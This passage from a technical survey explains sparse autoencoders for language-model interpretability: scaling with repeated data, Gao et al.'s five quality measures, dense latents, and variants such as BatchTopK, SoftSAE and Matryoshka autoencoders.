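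| Width | Budget of 128 million | Budget of 640 million | Budget of 1.28 billion | Best explained variance at 1.28 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 8 million (16×) | 20 million (32×) | 20 million (64×) | 0.653 |
| 32,000 | 16 million (8×) | 40 million (16×) | 40 million (32×) | 0.681 |
| 64,000 | 16 million (8×) | 80 million (8×) | 80 million (16×) | 0.703 |
| 128,000 | 16 million (8×) | 80 million (8×) | 160 million (8×) | 0.720 |

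The savings range from 8-fold to 64-fold. For the narrowest dictionary at the largest budget, 153 gigabytes of vectors did almost as well as 9.5 terabytes. Tightening the tolerance from 0.005 to 0.0025 reduces the saving for the widest dictionary at 640 million examples from 8-fold to 4-fold. Each configuration had only one training run, so chance differences between runs could move some entries by a step.

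To describe the pattern, Koriagin and colleagues converted repeated data into an equivalent amount of new data. If U distinct vectors fill a budget of N examples, each vector appears once and then repeats R = N/U − 1 times. The effective count is

    N_eff = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

The formula assumes that the value of each further repetition decays exponentially, at a rate set by R*. A repetition is worth nearly as much as a new example when R is much smaller than R*, but adds almost nothing when R is much larger. The total is worth at most 1 + R* times the distinct data.

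The fitted law for explained variance (EV) is

    EV = 0.760 − 0.328 × n^(−0.486) − 0.440 × N_eff^(−0.477)
    R* = 103.3 × n^(−0.526)

with n in thousands of latents and N_eff in millions of examples, the units that reproduce the measured values. Its typical error on the 96 runs was 0.005. When the group fitted it to the smallest and largest budgets only, it predicted the results for the middle budget with a typical error of 0.003. It was less accurate for a held-out width at small budgets.

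For a dictionary of 32,000 latents trained on 640 million examples, R* is 16.7. If those examples come from 40 million distinct vectors, each vector repeats 15 times and the effective count is about 436 million. The shortfall from 640 million lowers explained variance by only 0.004. With 5 million distinct vectors, each repeats 127 times, the effective count is only 88 million, and explained variance falls by 0.03.

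Wider dictionaries gain less from repeated data, with R* falling from about 24 at 16,000 latents to 8 at 128,000. This would make sense if the extra latents represent rarer features, which a small dataset can miss. A feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens has a 14% chance of being absent from 20 million independently sampled tokens, and repeating those tokens can't add it. It is almost certain to appear in 160 million such tokens, but tokens in real text aren't independent, so a real dataset may need to be larger.

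At the largest budget, the amount of distinct data needed doubled each time the width doubled, staying at about 1,250 vectors per latent. If this held up to 16 million latents, the dictionary would need about 20 billion distinct vectors, half of the 40 billion tokens in OpenAI's run on GPT-4, so repeating data would save little. This is a long extrapolation from a different model. The budgets were also still too small for the widest dictionary, whose explained variance rose from 0.711 to 0.720 between the two largest budgets.

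Smaller checks suggest the plateau doesn't depend on BatchTopK. On the same Llama layer with 32,000 latents, ordinary top-k reached an explained variance of 0.681, compared with 0.680 for BatchTopK, and 40 million distinct vectors were enough for both. JumpReLU levelled off at the same point. Reaching the plateau took 80 million distinct vectors on mathematical text and 40 million on Python code.

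The group's top-k autoencoders, with equal width and k, reached an explained variance of 0.796 on Qwen3-1.7B and 0.743 on Qwen3-8B, which agrees with Gao's finding that larger models are harder to reconstruct. In Llama, layer 15 was harder to reconstruct than layers 5 and 25, much as the middle layers were in Gemma.

The constants agree less well. The width exponent is −0.49 for Llama, against −0.16 for GPT-4 at the same k. The improvements are still similar: each doubling from 16,000 to 128,000 latents lowered the error on Llama by 0.028, 0.022 and 0.017, and the GPT-4 law gives 0.033, 0.029 and 0.026 over the same range. A fit that assigns more of the error to the floor leaves a smaller reducible part, which then has to shrink faster to match the same data. These laws are useful for predicting error within the range of widths measured, but their exponents and floors are much less reliable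 when taken separately.

### Lower error without more features

All these laws predict reconstruction error, not the quality of the latents. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, recommends measuring reconstruction, sparsity, the ability to distinguish meanings, and downstream loss separately.

In the Llama experiments, Koriagin and colleagues also scored 24 of their autoencoders on feature absorption, a fault in which a latent for a general property fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific latent represents that property instead. Training on a larger amount of distinct data improved reconstruction, but it tended to make absorption worse at widths of 32,000 and 64,000. Automated interpretability scores changed only modestly, and the accuracy of classifiers built on the latents hardly changed.

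In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) model training as allocating latents to features, and show how error could keep falling at larger scale without the autoencoder finding more features. If each feature is a single direction, and the i-th most common one occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+a), the best use of N latents is to cover the N most common features. The error comes from the features left out and falls as N^(−a), which reproduces the observed power law. In this case, every extra latent finds a new feature.

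The result can change when a feature has more than one dimension. The day of the week, for instance, might be represented as a position on a circle. A few latents can cover the circle roughly, and dozens can cover it more finely, each active on a short arc. In small experiments with L1-penalised autoencoders, the training loss kept falling slightly as more latents divided up a circle. The top-k rule has no penalty to lower, but training could still favour dividing the circle among more latents, because a latent that matches an arc closely leaves more of the k places free for other features.

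Suppose that the error on such a feature falls as m^(−b) when it has m latents. If b is smaller than a, adding latents to common features keeps reducing the total error more than representing rare ones does. When every feature behaves this way, the number of features found grows only as N^((1+b)/(1+a)), so the share of latents that represent new features shrinks as N grows. In one simulation, a single common feature of this kind took up most of the dictionary, and 100 million latents covered only 3 million features.

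The model simplifies a great deal by assuming that features occupy perpendicular subspaces and that each latent serves only one feature. The outcome also depends on the feature's shape. When the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, adding latents soon stopped helping. Michaud and colleagues think this may be closer to the geometry of real networks, in which case the problem might be minor.

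It is unclear whether latents in language model autoencoders keep finding new features or mostly subdivide old ones, because nobody knows the true frequencies of features or the shapes of the manifolds. The scaling curve doesn't show which is true, because the error follows a power law in both cases, with exponent −a in the first and −b in the second.

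## How Gao et al. measured the quality of features

An infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 would act as a lookup table, reconstructing every input perfectly without explaining anything. Gao et al. note that it would need no training, because its random starting directions are already optimal at infinite width.

An L1 penalty doesn't prevent this. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that with enough width, an L1-penalised dictionary has an optimal solution with one latent per data point. Suppose two latents with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) rebuild the vector (3, 1) with values of 2.25 and 1.25, for a total penalty of 3.5. One latent pointing along (3, 1) rebuilds it with a value of √10, or about 3.16, so the penalty is lower when the vector has its own latent.

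Gao's group therefore evaluated autoencoders in five other ways, mostly on GPT-2 small.

### Downstream loss

Gao et al. first measured how much the language model's downstream loss rose above its original value when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the original activations. They also measured the KL divergence between the model's predicted probabilities with the original activations and those with the reconstruction. When only the width varied, both measures followed a clean power law in normalised MSE. Lower squared error was therefore a good guide to better predictions among autoencoders of the same design and k.

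Normalised MSE was a worse guide to the damage to predictions across layers and token positions. In the last two layers of GPT-2 small, it could be lower than in earlier layers even though predictions were damaged more. The same mismatch occurred at the first token of a passage, where the activation vector is mostly one very large component. This component is easy to reconstruct but seems to matter mainly for attention from later tokens. The part that predicts the next token is small by comparison, so errors in it barely affect the MSE.

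A rise in loss is hard to judge in absolute terms. Earlier work, including the Gated autoencoder paper by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, compared it with the rise from replacing the vector with zeros:

    loss recovered = 1 − (loss with x̂ − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

By this measure, OpenAI's 16-million-latent autoencoder scored 98.2% on GPT-4. But Gao and colleagues found that a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute would match GPT-4's loss with the reconstruction inserted.

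The two figures are compatible because zeroing the residual stream erases everything the earlier layers computed, which makes the denominator very large. For example, if a model's loss is 2 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) and zeroing the vector raises it to 12, a score of 98.2% still allows the loss to rise by 0.18 nats, or 9%. If loss falls as C^(−0.05), where C is compute, making up that 9% takes 5.6 times as much compute.

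The compute measure is more informative, but it requires a series of comparable models trained with different amounts of compute, which few outsiders have. *Gemma Scope* (2024) uses the rise in loss as its main measure of fidelity. Figures in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) allow a rough compute comparison for the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same amount of text. Reconstruction raised the loss of Pythia-6.9B from 2.97 to 3.20 nats, slightly above the 3.19 of an unmodified Pythia-1.4B. By this measure, the larger model lost the benefit of about four fifths of its training compute.

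A model can match a smaller model's average loss and still make different mistakes, so the compute figure doesn't show which abilities GPT-4 lost. OpenAI suggested that fully mapping a frontier model's concepts might take billions or trillions of latents.

### Probe loss

Gao et al. collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks to check whether an autoencoder has the latents they would expect in a good one, such as a latent for French text. Nine tasks concern the language of a text and 21 concern two-word phrases such as "blood pressure". Others cover the topic of a news story, a person's occupation, toxic comments, and moral judgements.

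For each task, they fitted a one-variable logistic regression to every latent in turn and kept the best:

    min over i, w, b of E[ −y log σ(w zᵢ + b) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(w zᵢ + b)) ]

Here y is the label (0 or 1), zᵢ is the score of latent i, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The result is a prediction loss, so lower is better. Gao et al. averaged it over the tasks. On a task with equal numbers of yes and no answers, always predicting 50% gives a loss of 0.693.

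On GPT-2 small, wider dictionaries generally did better, and top-k generally did better than ReLU. Both kinds of autoencoder did much better than the residual stream's individual channels. On GPT-4, the best single channels had an average probe loss of 0.600, and the autoencoders had a lower loss. The autoencoders' probe loss kept falling during training, even though training used no labels. In the 16-million-latent autoencoder, latents that matched the tasks began to appear after about 10 billion tokens.

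A wider dictionary also gives the search more chances to find a good match by luck, but this effect should be small. On a task with 1,000 balanced examples, the best of 16 million independent, meaningless latents would beat guessing by only about 0.015 nats.

A more serious problem is that zᵢ is the latent's score before the top-k rule applies. A latent can therefore do well on a task even if the rule rarely selects it, and the information would then be missing from the sparse code that people read. Gao and colleagues also assumed that they knew which features a model should have, and over a third of their tasks concern fixed phrases. They acknowledged this assumption and called the results quite noisy. Single channels are also an easy baseline to beat. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that partly random autoencoders came close to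 trained ones on a similar probing test.

### Explanations that are too broad

Probes can find only the features that someone thought to test for. The alternative is to start from a latent, write an explanation of when it activates, and check that explanation. The explanation's *recall* is the share of the latent's activations that it predicts, and its *precision* is the share of its predictions that are correct.

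*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard automated method. One language model describes a neuron, a second predicts the neuron's activations from that description, and the score measures how well the predictions match the actual activations. While working on that project, Leo Gao found a neuron that responds to "stop" in "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word *stop*" scored well even though it was far too broad.

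Suppose a large text contains "stop" 1,000 times, and the neuron is active on 50 of them and nowhere else. The explanation has a recall of 100% and a precision of 5%. The score can fail to reflect this low precision because, as EleutherAI points out, random text is a weak test of precision. Most random passages don't contain "stop", so the explanation can't produce false positives on them. The problem gets worse in wider dictionaries, whose latents tend to be more specific.

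*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL and found high error rates even among the ones GPT-4 was most confident in. EleutherAI gave a language model explanations of latents from a top-k autoencoder with about 131,000 latents, trained on GPT-2, and asked it to write sentences that would activate those latents. For a significant fraction of the explanations, none of the sentences activated the latent. Either the explanations left out something essential or the model wrote poor examples.

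### Neuron to Graph

Measuring precision properly means making predictions on a lot of text, which is very expensive if GPT-4 has to make them. Gao and colleagues turned to a cheaper method from Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, which describes a neuron by the short token sequences that activate it. The original version processed all 18,432 MLP neurons of a six-layer model in about 48 hours on one modest GPU. OpenAI's version builds an explanation as follows:

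1. Take up to 16 random passages on which the latent is active. Shorten each from the left to the shortest ending that still produces at least half the original activation.
2. Replace each remaining token in turn with a meaningless padding token. If the latent stays active, that position becomes a wildcard.
3. Insert padding at the start to see whether the latent depends on the absolute position in the text.
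4. Store the resulting patterns in a tree. To make a prediction, start at the current token and read backwards, looking for a path that matches.

Suppose a latent is active on the last word of "so please don't ever stop". If "ever stop" activates it too weakly but "don't ever stop" activates it strongly, the method keeps those three words. If replacing "ever" makes no difference, the pattern becomes "don't * stop". The method will not match "can't ever stop" unless another of the 16 passages yields a pattern that does, so recall depends on the sample. Gao et al. measured recall on another 16 activations.

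Latents from wide dictionaries with a small k were the easiest to explain this way. Top-k latents had more than 1.5 times the recall of ReLU latents at the same width and a similar L0, and over 0.9 times the precision. Gao et al. took this as evidence that top-k removes weak, spurious activations, which no simple pattern would predict.

The results vary widely between latents. Gao et al. show one that is active on words such as "pranks" and "puns", and its explanation has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. Another is active in strings of digits such as dates, times and log entries, and its explanation has a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. A low score may mean that the latent has no consistent meaning, or that it has one that token patterns can't express. For example, a latent that reliably detected sarcasm would probably still score low.

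The test can also be too easy when latents are active often. With 2,048 latents and k = 512, the average latent is active on a quarter of all tokens, so an explanation that always predicts activity has a recall of 100% and a precision of 25%. Many latents in that autoencoder were far more active than average, which made them trivial to explain. Precision and recall also only measure whether a latent is active, so an explanation gets no credit for predicting how strongly it activates.

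### Running GPT-2 on the explanations

The fourth measure, explanation reconstruction, tests how well the language model works with only the parts of the latents that the explanations capture. Gao and colleagues replaced each latent's true activation with a simulated one predicted from the latent's token patterns. They decoded the simulated latents, inserted the result into layer 8 of GPT-2, and measured the downstream loss.

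They first multiplied each simulated value by a constant c, chosen to minimise the average of (a − cs)²:

    c = E[sa] / E[s²]

This makes precision important. Suppose an explanation predicts a value of 1 on a set of tokens, and the latent's true value is 4 on half of them and 0 on the rest. Then c = 2, so the latent contributes at half strength where it should be active and also contributes where it should be inactive. Errors in frequently active latents do more damage because they affect more tokens.

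In the best case, GPT-2 running on simulated latents predicted text better than a bigram model, which uses only the current token to predict the next. The explanations therefore captured more than the identity of the current token, but they left most of what the real latents contributed to GPT-2's predictions unexplained.

Wider and sparser autoencoders gave the best downstream loss when activations were simulated from the explanations. With real activations, a larger k gives a better downstream loss, so in this test the easier explanations of sparser autoencoders more than made up for their less accurate reconstruction. That balance might change with an explanation method that could describe more than token patterns.

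### Sparsity of ablation effects

Some latents are easier to understand from their effects than from the text that activates them. EleutherAI describes one in a Pythia model that is active on assorted function words and punctuation marks, with no apparent theme, but that makes "her", "she", "herself" and similar words more likely.

Gao and colleagues reasoned that if a language model's computation is sparse, a natural feature should affect only a few of its outputs. They took one token in a text and set its active latents to zero one at a time. For each latent, they recorded the change in every logit (the model's raw score for each possible next token) at 16 positions, starting from the edited token or later. At each position they subtracted the median change, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the predictions unchanged. They then calculated

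    (L1 / L2)² / (V × T)

where L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares, V is the size of the vocabulary and T = 16.

The squared ratio acts as an effective count of affected outputs. If m logits change by the same amount and the rest don't, it equals m. Uneven changes give a lower count. For example, one change of 10 and four of 1 give 14²/104, or about 1.9. Dividing by V × T turns the count into a fraction. For random, normally distributed changes, the fraction is 2/π, or 64%.

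Removing a residual stream channel from GPT-2 small gave 60%, almost the same as random changes, while removing a latent gave 10% to 14%. The latents' effects are clearly narrower, but still broad in absolute terms. In GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, 10% to 14% corresponds to roughly 5,000 to 7,000 tokens at each position.

The measure depends on the assumption that good features have narrow effects, which is plausible for a feature that closes a quotation but less so for one that changes the language. A latent for French ought to affect thousands of tokens, and it would score worse for doing so.

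### Where the measures disagree

Wider dictionaries generally did better on every measure. The effect of k was mixed:

| Measure | Wider dictionary | Larger k, below 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream loss | Better | Better |
| Probe loss | Better | Mostly better |
| Token-pattern explanations | Better | Worse |
| Explanation reconstruction | Better | Worse |
| Sparsity of ablation effects | Better | Better |

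Choosing a layer involves a similar trade-off. In GPT-2 small, latents from earlier layers had better token-pattern explanations, while latents from later layers did better on probes and had sparser effects.

At k = 512, probe loss and ablation sparsity both got worse. When k is that close to the 768 dimensions of the activation vectors, the autoencoder can learn the k directions along which the data varies most, much as principal component analysis does, instead of sparse features. It can then use nearly all of those directions on every token. Latents can't be negative, so each direction needs two latents, one for each end, and 512 directions need 1,024. About half of these are active on any token, which matches the limit of 512. Even a dictionary of 2,048 latents is large enough for this.

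To look for dense solutions, Gao and colleagues measured how often the 768 most active latents in each autoencoder were on. Dense solutions began to appear at about k = 256 and were clear at k = 512, where the latents were also noticeably harder to interpret and adding more of them reduced the reconstruction error much less. They also tried explanation scores from a language model, using 400 random latents per autoencoder. The scores gave some sign of the dense solutions but showed no other clear trend.

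The five measures therefore show that a k of 512 is too high for GPT-2 small, but they don't identify a best value. Two months later, *Gemma Scope* reported that researchers still had no agreed measure of quality, and *SAEBench* (2025) tested autoencoders on a broader set of tasks.

### What the latents looked like

Gao et al. also inspected many latents by hand. They found that most latents in GPT-2 small seemed interpretable, even when judged from random activations rather than the strongest ones. Removing a latent usually changed the model's predictions in a way that fitted the text where the latent was active.

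One latent is active when an unexpected token breaks a repeated pattern, as when A B C D is followed later by A B X. It raises the probability of further breaks, and of D right after X, as if the pattern had resumed. Another is active inside quotation marks, especially inside two nested sets. It raises the probability of closing marks, including single tokens that close both sets.

The GPT-4 latents tended to be more complex. Some responded to the same concept in several languages, and others to technical ideas such as rings in algebra. OpenAI featured one labelled as phrases about things, especially humans, being flawed. Its example passages include one on a bad day with a toddler and one on software with "warts". But in another, the writer marvels at the perfection of a visual image, so the latent may respond to perfection more generally.

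Hand-picked examples like these are weak evidence of what a typical latent is like, so the paper also shows three latents chosen at random. One is active around the word "Academy", including its Polish form, and another in code comments. The third seems to respond to phrases where "by" introduces a means, as in "connected by the conduit". All three have recognisable patterns, though few people would think to look for them.

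Gao et al. also found that latents fell into two loose clusters. About a quarter of them lay mostly in a subspace with a quarter of the dimensions, and each was active on fewer than about 100 different vocabulary tokens. The rest could be active on up to 1,000. The latents in the smaller cluster therefore seem to respond to particular words more than to ideas.

### Dense latents and opposing pairs

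The most active latents were similar in every GPT-2 small autoencoder that Gao and colleagues inspected. The top two track position within the passage. The third, active on about 30% of tokens, takes nearly the same high value on every first token and much lower values elsewhere. They guessed that the lower values were interference from overlapping directions. Another latent, active on about 20% of tokens, responds most strongly to repetitive text such as lists of dates or chess moves, but activations sampled at random usually look unrelated.

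Some of these latents have a partner that points in almost exactly the opposite direction. The less active latent in each pair always seemed uninterpretable. Gao and colleagues suspected that training had gone wrong and that the less active one served to cancel the other's false activations.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, give a different explanation. They trained a top-k autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions used by its dense latents from the activation vectors, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder formed very few dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of sparser latents, dense latents formed as before. This is good evidence that the dense latents reflect something in the language model rather than a fault in training.

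An opposing pair of latents can represent a quantity, such as position in a passage, that varies in both directions around a typical value. Latents can't be negative, so the autoencoder needs one for each side. Dorrell proved that for one-dimensional data and an L1 penalty, an opposing pair is the best solution when the quantity is away from its minimum more than half the time, and a single latent is best otherwise. The proof doesn't cover the top-k rule, but Sun and colleagues found such pairs in top-k autoencoders on GPT-2 and Gemma.

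Sun and colleagues also found that some dense latents in Gemma track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, some affect how confident the model's predictions are, and some promote words beginning with a particular letter. These roles account for less than half of the dense latents, and they think some of the rest may be noisy mixtures of sparse features. Some of the uninterpretable partners in GPT-2 could still be such mixtures.

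Unclear activations also occurred outside the dense latents. Gao et al. listed as a limitation that a large fraction of random activations, especially in GPT-4, were not yet adequately monosemantic, meaning that they did not fit a single concept. OpenAI added that many latents had no clear pattern and that it had no good way to check whether an interpretation was valid. Gao et al. thought that better methods, wider dictionaries and more training might solve the problem with monosemanticity. More scale alone would not provide a good way to check interpretations.

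## Variants that relax or restructure the budget of active latents

Some tokens need far more description than others, but a top-k autoencoder uses k latents for every token. The marker at the start of a text always has the same activation vector, because nothing precedes it, while the vector for a word late in a story may encode the word's meaning, its grammatical role and part of the plot. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) estimated the intrinsic dimension of activation vectors at each position in a text for two language models. The dimension rose steadily with position, but stayed nearly constant in an artificial signal with the same statistics at every position. Intrinsic dimension is only a rough proxy for the number of features present, but the trend is consistent with the higher reconstruction errors that Gao's group saw later in a passage.

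### Spending the budget over a batch

BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda introduced in December 2024, applies the limit to a batch of n tokens instead of to each token. It keeps the n × k largest values in the batch and sets the rest to zero. The squared error and the auxiliary loss for dead latents stay the same.

If a batch has two tokens, A and B, with k = 2 and four latents whose directions are perpendicular, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the values the rule drops.

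| Token | Scores | Top-k keeps | Error | BatchTopK keeps | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, 3, 0.5 | 5, 4 | 9.25 | 5, 4, 3 | 0.25 |
| B | 2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | 2, 0.4 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.26 |

Both rules use four active latents, but the total error falls from 9.35 to 0.51. No other choice of four latents does better when the latents' directions are perpendicular, but when directions overlap, a latent with a large value may duplicate what others supply, so ranking by size is only a heuristic. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed essentially the same rule at about the same time and named the assumption that larger values matter more the Monotonic Importance Heuristic.

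The code for a token now depends on which other tokens are in its batch. If B shared a batch with a token C with scores 0.35, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, B would keep three latents instead of one. That would make a single text awkward to interpret, so a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule after training. The threshold is the smallest value that survived in a batch, averaged over many batches. Here the smallest surviving values are 2 in the first batch and 0.3 in the second, so the threshold is 1.15. A then keeps three latents, B keeps one and C keeps none. Real batches held 4,096 tokens, so their smallest surviving values should vary much less.

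With this threshold, a BatchTopK autoencoder is a JumpReLU autoencoder whose latents all share one threshold. The practical difference is that an experimenter training a BatchTopK autoencoder chooses the average number of active latents directly instead of searching for a penalty that produces it.

### How much the batch rule gains

Bussmann's group trained autoencoders on activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 small and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using a billion tokens and setting k to 16, 32 or 64. On both models, BatchTopK generally had a lower normalised MSE than top-k and damaged the model's predictions less. The number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80. Most of the tokens with very few active latents were start-of-text markers, which always have the same vector, so a single latent can reproduce it.

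On GPT-2 small, BatchTopK had better reconstruction and downstream loss than JumpReLU. On Gemma, it reconstructed the activation vectors better at every k, but its downstream loss was better only at k = 16. One possible reason is that JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, while BatchTopK uses a single threshold for all of them, but the experiment did not test this. The group also did not measure interpretability, which they expected to be similar to that of top-k because the designs are so close.

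Later runs suggest that BatchTopK's advantage over top-k is small. The two rules tied in the Llama-3.1-8B experiments by Koriagin and colleagues. On web text with Gemma 2 2B, Lubana's group measured a normalised MSE of 0.144 for top-k and 0.139 for BatchTopK. The gaps on stories and code were similarly small.

Some apparent gains also come from using more latents than intended. In *SoftSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a shared space. At a target of k = 140 active latents, BatchTopK explained 94.3% of the variance and top-k 93.3%, but BatchTopK's fixed threshold kept an average of 153 latents. On Gemma 2 2B, with a target of 20, the threshold kept slightly fewer latents than intended, and BatchTopK's lead was smaller, at 83.1% to 82.8%.

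The two-token example makes the batch rule look much better than this because top-k dropped a value of 3 while keeping one of 0.4. In a trained autoencoder, the values near the cut-off are probably closer together, so moving a place from one token to another would change little. BatchTopK's flexibility may still matter to someone reading the codes, since they no longer have to explain a fixed number of latents for a simple token.

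### Budgets per latent and budgets predicted from the input

Ayonrinde also tried dividing the budget among latents instead of tokens. In a Feature Choice autoencoder, each latent keeps its m largest values in the batch, much as in Makhzani and Frey's 2014 winner-take-all autoencoder, except that m differs between latents. Ayonrinde found that the activation frequencies of latents in OpenAI's released autoencoders closely followed a Zipf curve, in which frequency falls roughly in inverse proportion to rank. Feature Choice uses such a curve to set m for each latent.

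Every latent activates in every batch, so none can die. However, the quota also prevents a latent from being reserved for a rare feature. Ayonrinde's basic batch had 1,536 tokens, so a feature that occurs once in 10,000 tokens would be missing from most batches, and its latent would have to activate on something else. On GPT-2 small, Feature Choice and the batch-wide rule both preserved the model's predictions better than top-k at the same sparsity. Ayonrinde trained with the batch-wide rule first and applied the quotas only in a final fine-tuning stage.

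Stępień and colleagues object to BatchTopK for a different reason. Several latents can respond to the same thing, so a token with many high scores need not be complex. They call the variation in this count "largely incidental". Their SoftSAE uses a small extra network to predict k for each input. Ordinary top-k selection gives this network no gradient, so training begins with a smooth version that multiplies each latent by a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights summing to the predicted k. A penalty discourages the average prediction from exceeding the target. For the last part of training, they freeze the extra network and switch to the exact top-k rule, because otherwise the autoencoder could encode information in latents with tiny weights.

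The predictions look sensible on images, with a low k for a single bird against a plain sky and a high k for a cluttered scene or one containing text. Blurring or painting over parts of an image lowers the prediction. But on Gemma 2 2B at a target of 20, SoftSAE explained 82.1% of the variance with 18 active latents, which is no better than the simpler rules after allowing for the two fewer latents. Training took six hours instead of two and a half. Choosing the number of latents more carefully therefore does not seem to remove much of the reconstruction error, though it may still affect the latents themselves.

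### What each rule assumes about the number of features

Lubana and colleagues make the assumptions behind these designs explicit by treating training as Bayesian inference. Minimising squared error plus a penalty is equivalent to finding the most probable code z for an activation vector, if the probability of z before seeing the vector (the prior) is

    P(z) ∝ exp(−penalty(z))

The L1 penalty corresponds to a Laplace prior, under which each latent is independent of the others and small values are more likely than large ones. The top-k constraint acts like a penalty of λ(L0 − k)² with λ made as large as necessary, so all the probability falls on codes with exactly k active latents. BatchTopK constrains only the average number of active latents over the batch, so the number can vary from token to token.

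| Design | Number of active latents on a token | Which latents | Their values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | Varies | Independent of one another | Small values more likely |
| Top-k | Exactly k | Every set of k equally likely | All equally likely, up to a limit |
| BatchTopK | Varies, with an average of k | Every set of a given size equally likely | All equally likely, up to a limit |
| JumpReLU | Varies, with no set average | Every set of a given size equally likely | All equally likely, up to a limit |

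The assumption that every set of latents is equally likely is false, since some latents are active thousands of times as often as others. But it matters less than the assumption of a fixed count, because the top-k rule enforces the number of active latents, while training can still produce any pattern of frequencies.

Lubana's group raises a broader objection to all four designs. Each design's prior treats the tokens of a text as independent draws from one distribution, so the expected number of active latents is the same on the fifth token as on the five-hundredth. But real activation vectors depend heavily on their context. In the group's measurements, the vectors of the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current one. The problem is serious for top-k, which cannot give later tokens more latents, and milder for BatchTopK, which can do so if those tokens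 have higher scores.

A budget that is too small can also give nearly identical activation vectors different active latents. If the vectors near some point can vary in m independent directions and k is less than m, a fixed set of k latents can reproduce only k of those directions. An accurate autoencoder therefore has to switch to different latents as the vector moves, even though nothing has changed abruptly in the language model.

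The group's alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation vector in two. An attention layer predicts one part from the preceding tokens, and a top-k or BatchTopK code represents the rest, so slow-moving context doesn't use up the sparse budget. The method matched BatchTopK's normalised MSE of 0.139 on web text, and did better on stories and slightly worse on code. The predicted part tracked the events of a story much more closely than ordinary latents did, but it isn't a sparse code, so readers can't interpret it one latent at a time.

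### Matryoshka autoencoders

The budget also affects what the latents represent. When few latents can be active at once, training can reduce the number needed by merging a specific feature with the general one that always accompanies it.

Suppose the activation vector for most punctuation marks is p, and the vector for a comma is p + c, where p and c are perpendicular and have length 1. The natural dictionary has one latent for p and another for c, both active on a comma. But a single latent pointing along p + c can reconstruct the comma by itself, which leaves room in the budget for another latent. The punctuation latent then stops activating on commas, an effect called feature absorption. Wider dictionaries have more room for such specialised latents.

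Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the loss to discourage it. They put the latents in a fixed order and require several nested portions of the dictionary, called prefixes, each to reconstruct the input without help from the rest:

    loss = Σ over m of ‖x − x̂₍m₎‖²

Here x̂₍m₎ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. The full loss also includes the usual auxiliary term. On Gemma 2 2B, m took the values 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. BatchTopK selects the active latents once, over the whole dictionary, and each prefix uses those it contains.

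In the comma example, suppose that the punctuation latent is in the smallest prefix and the comma latent is only in the full dictionary. If the punctuation latent is off, the smaller prefixes can't reconstruct any of the comma, and each has a squared error of 2. If it is on, the error is 1. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the error of each of the four smaller prefixes, and it lowers the loss only if another latent can use the freed place to reduce the error by more than that. The loss is usually lowest when the punctuation latent stays on and the comma latent supplies only c.

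The same pressure should put general latents early in the order, because a small prefix must reconstruct every input. But a latent that is useful in a small prefix may not match the general feature exactly. *HiPACE* (2026) analyses the extreme case of a first prefix with one latent and concludes that the latent points along the shared direction only under a further assumption, for example about how the data are centred. Without such an assumption, the average input also contains some of every specific feature.

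Chanin and colleagues identify how this problem arises in practice. The inner prefixes are narrow autoencoders, so they are prone to hedging, the merging of correlated features. For example, let p be the general punctuation direction and c the comma direction. If half of all punctuation marks are commas and the punctuation latent adds the same vector each time, adding p gives the smallest prefix an average squared error of 0.5. Adding p + 0.5c lowers the error to 0.25, so the latent still represents punctuation in general but also includes part of the comma direction.

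Hedging adds part of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it, so Chanin's group tried to make the two effects cancel by changing the relative weights of the prefixes. In a toy model with the right weights, the effects cancelled almost exactly. On several benchmark tasks, a compound multiplier of about 0.75 worked better than equal weights. The group does not expect any weighting to remove both faults completely, since the right balance can differ between pairs of features.

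The basic mechanism works in small experiments. Bussmann and colleagues generated data from a known tree of features, in which specific features occur only with their parents. An ordinary autoencoder's parent latents switched off when their children were active, while the Matryoshka version recovered the tree. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an ordinary dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents kept the broad latent intact and also had separate ones for "Lily" and "Sue".

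However, the Matryoshka autoencoder explained slightly less of the variance than BatchTopK (70% compared with 72%, with an average of 40 active latents on Gemma 2 2B) and took about 50% longer to train. The loss of accuracy is expected, since merging features is an efficient way to reconstruct vectors with few latents. At higher L0, the two had comparable downstream loss.

### Transcoders and a budget shared across layers

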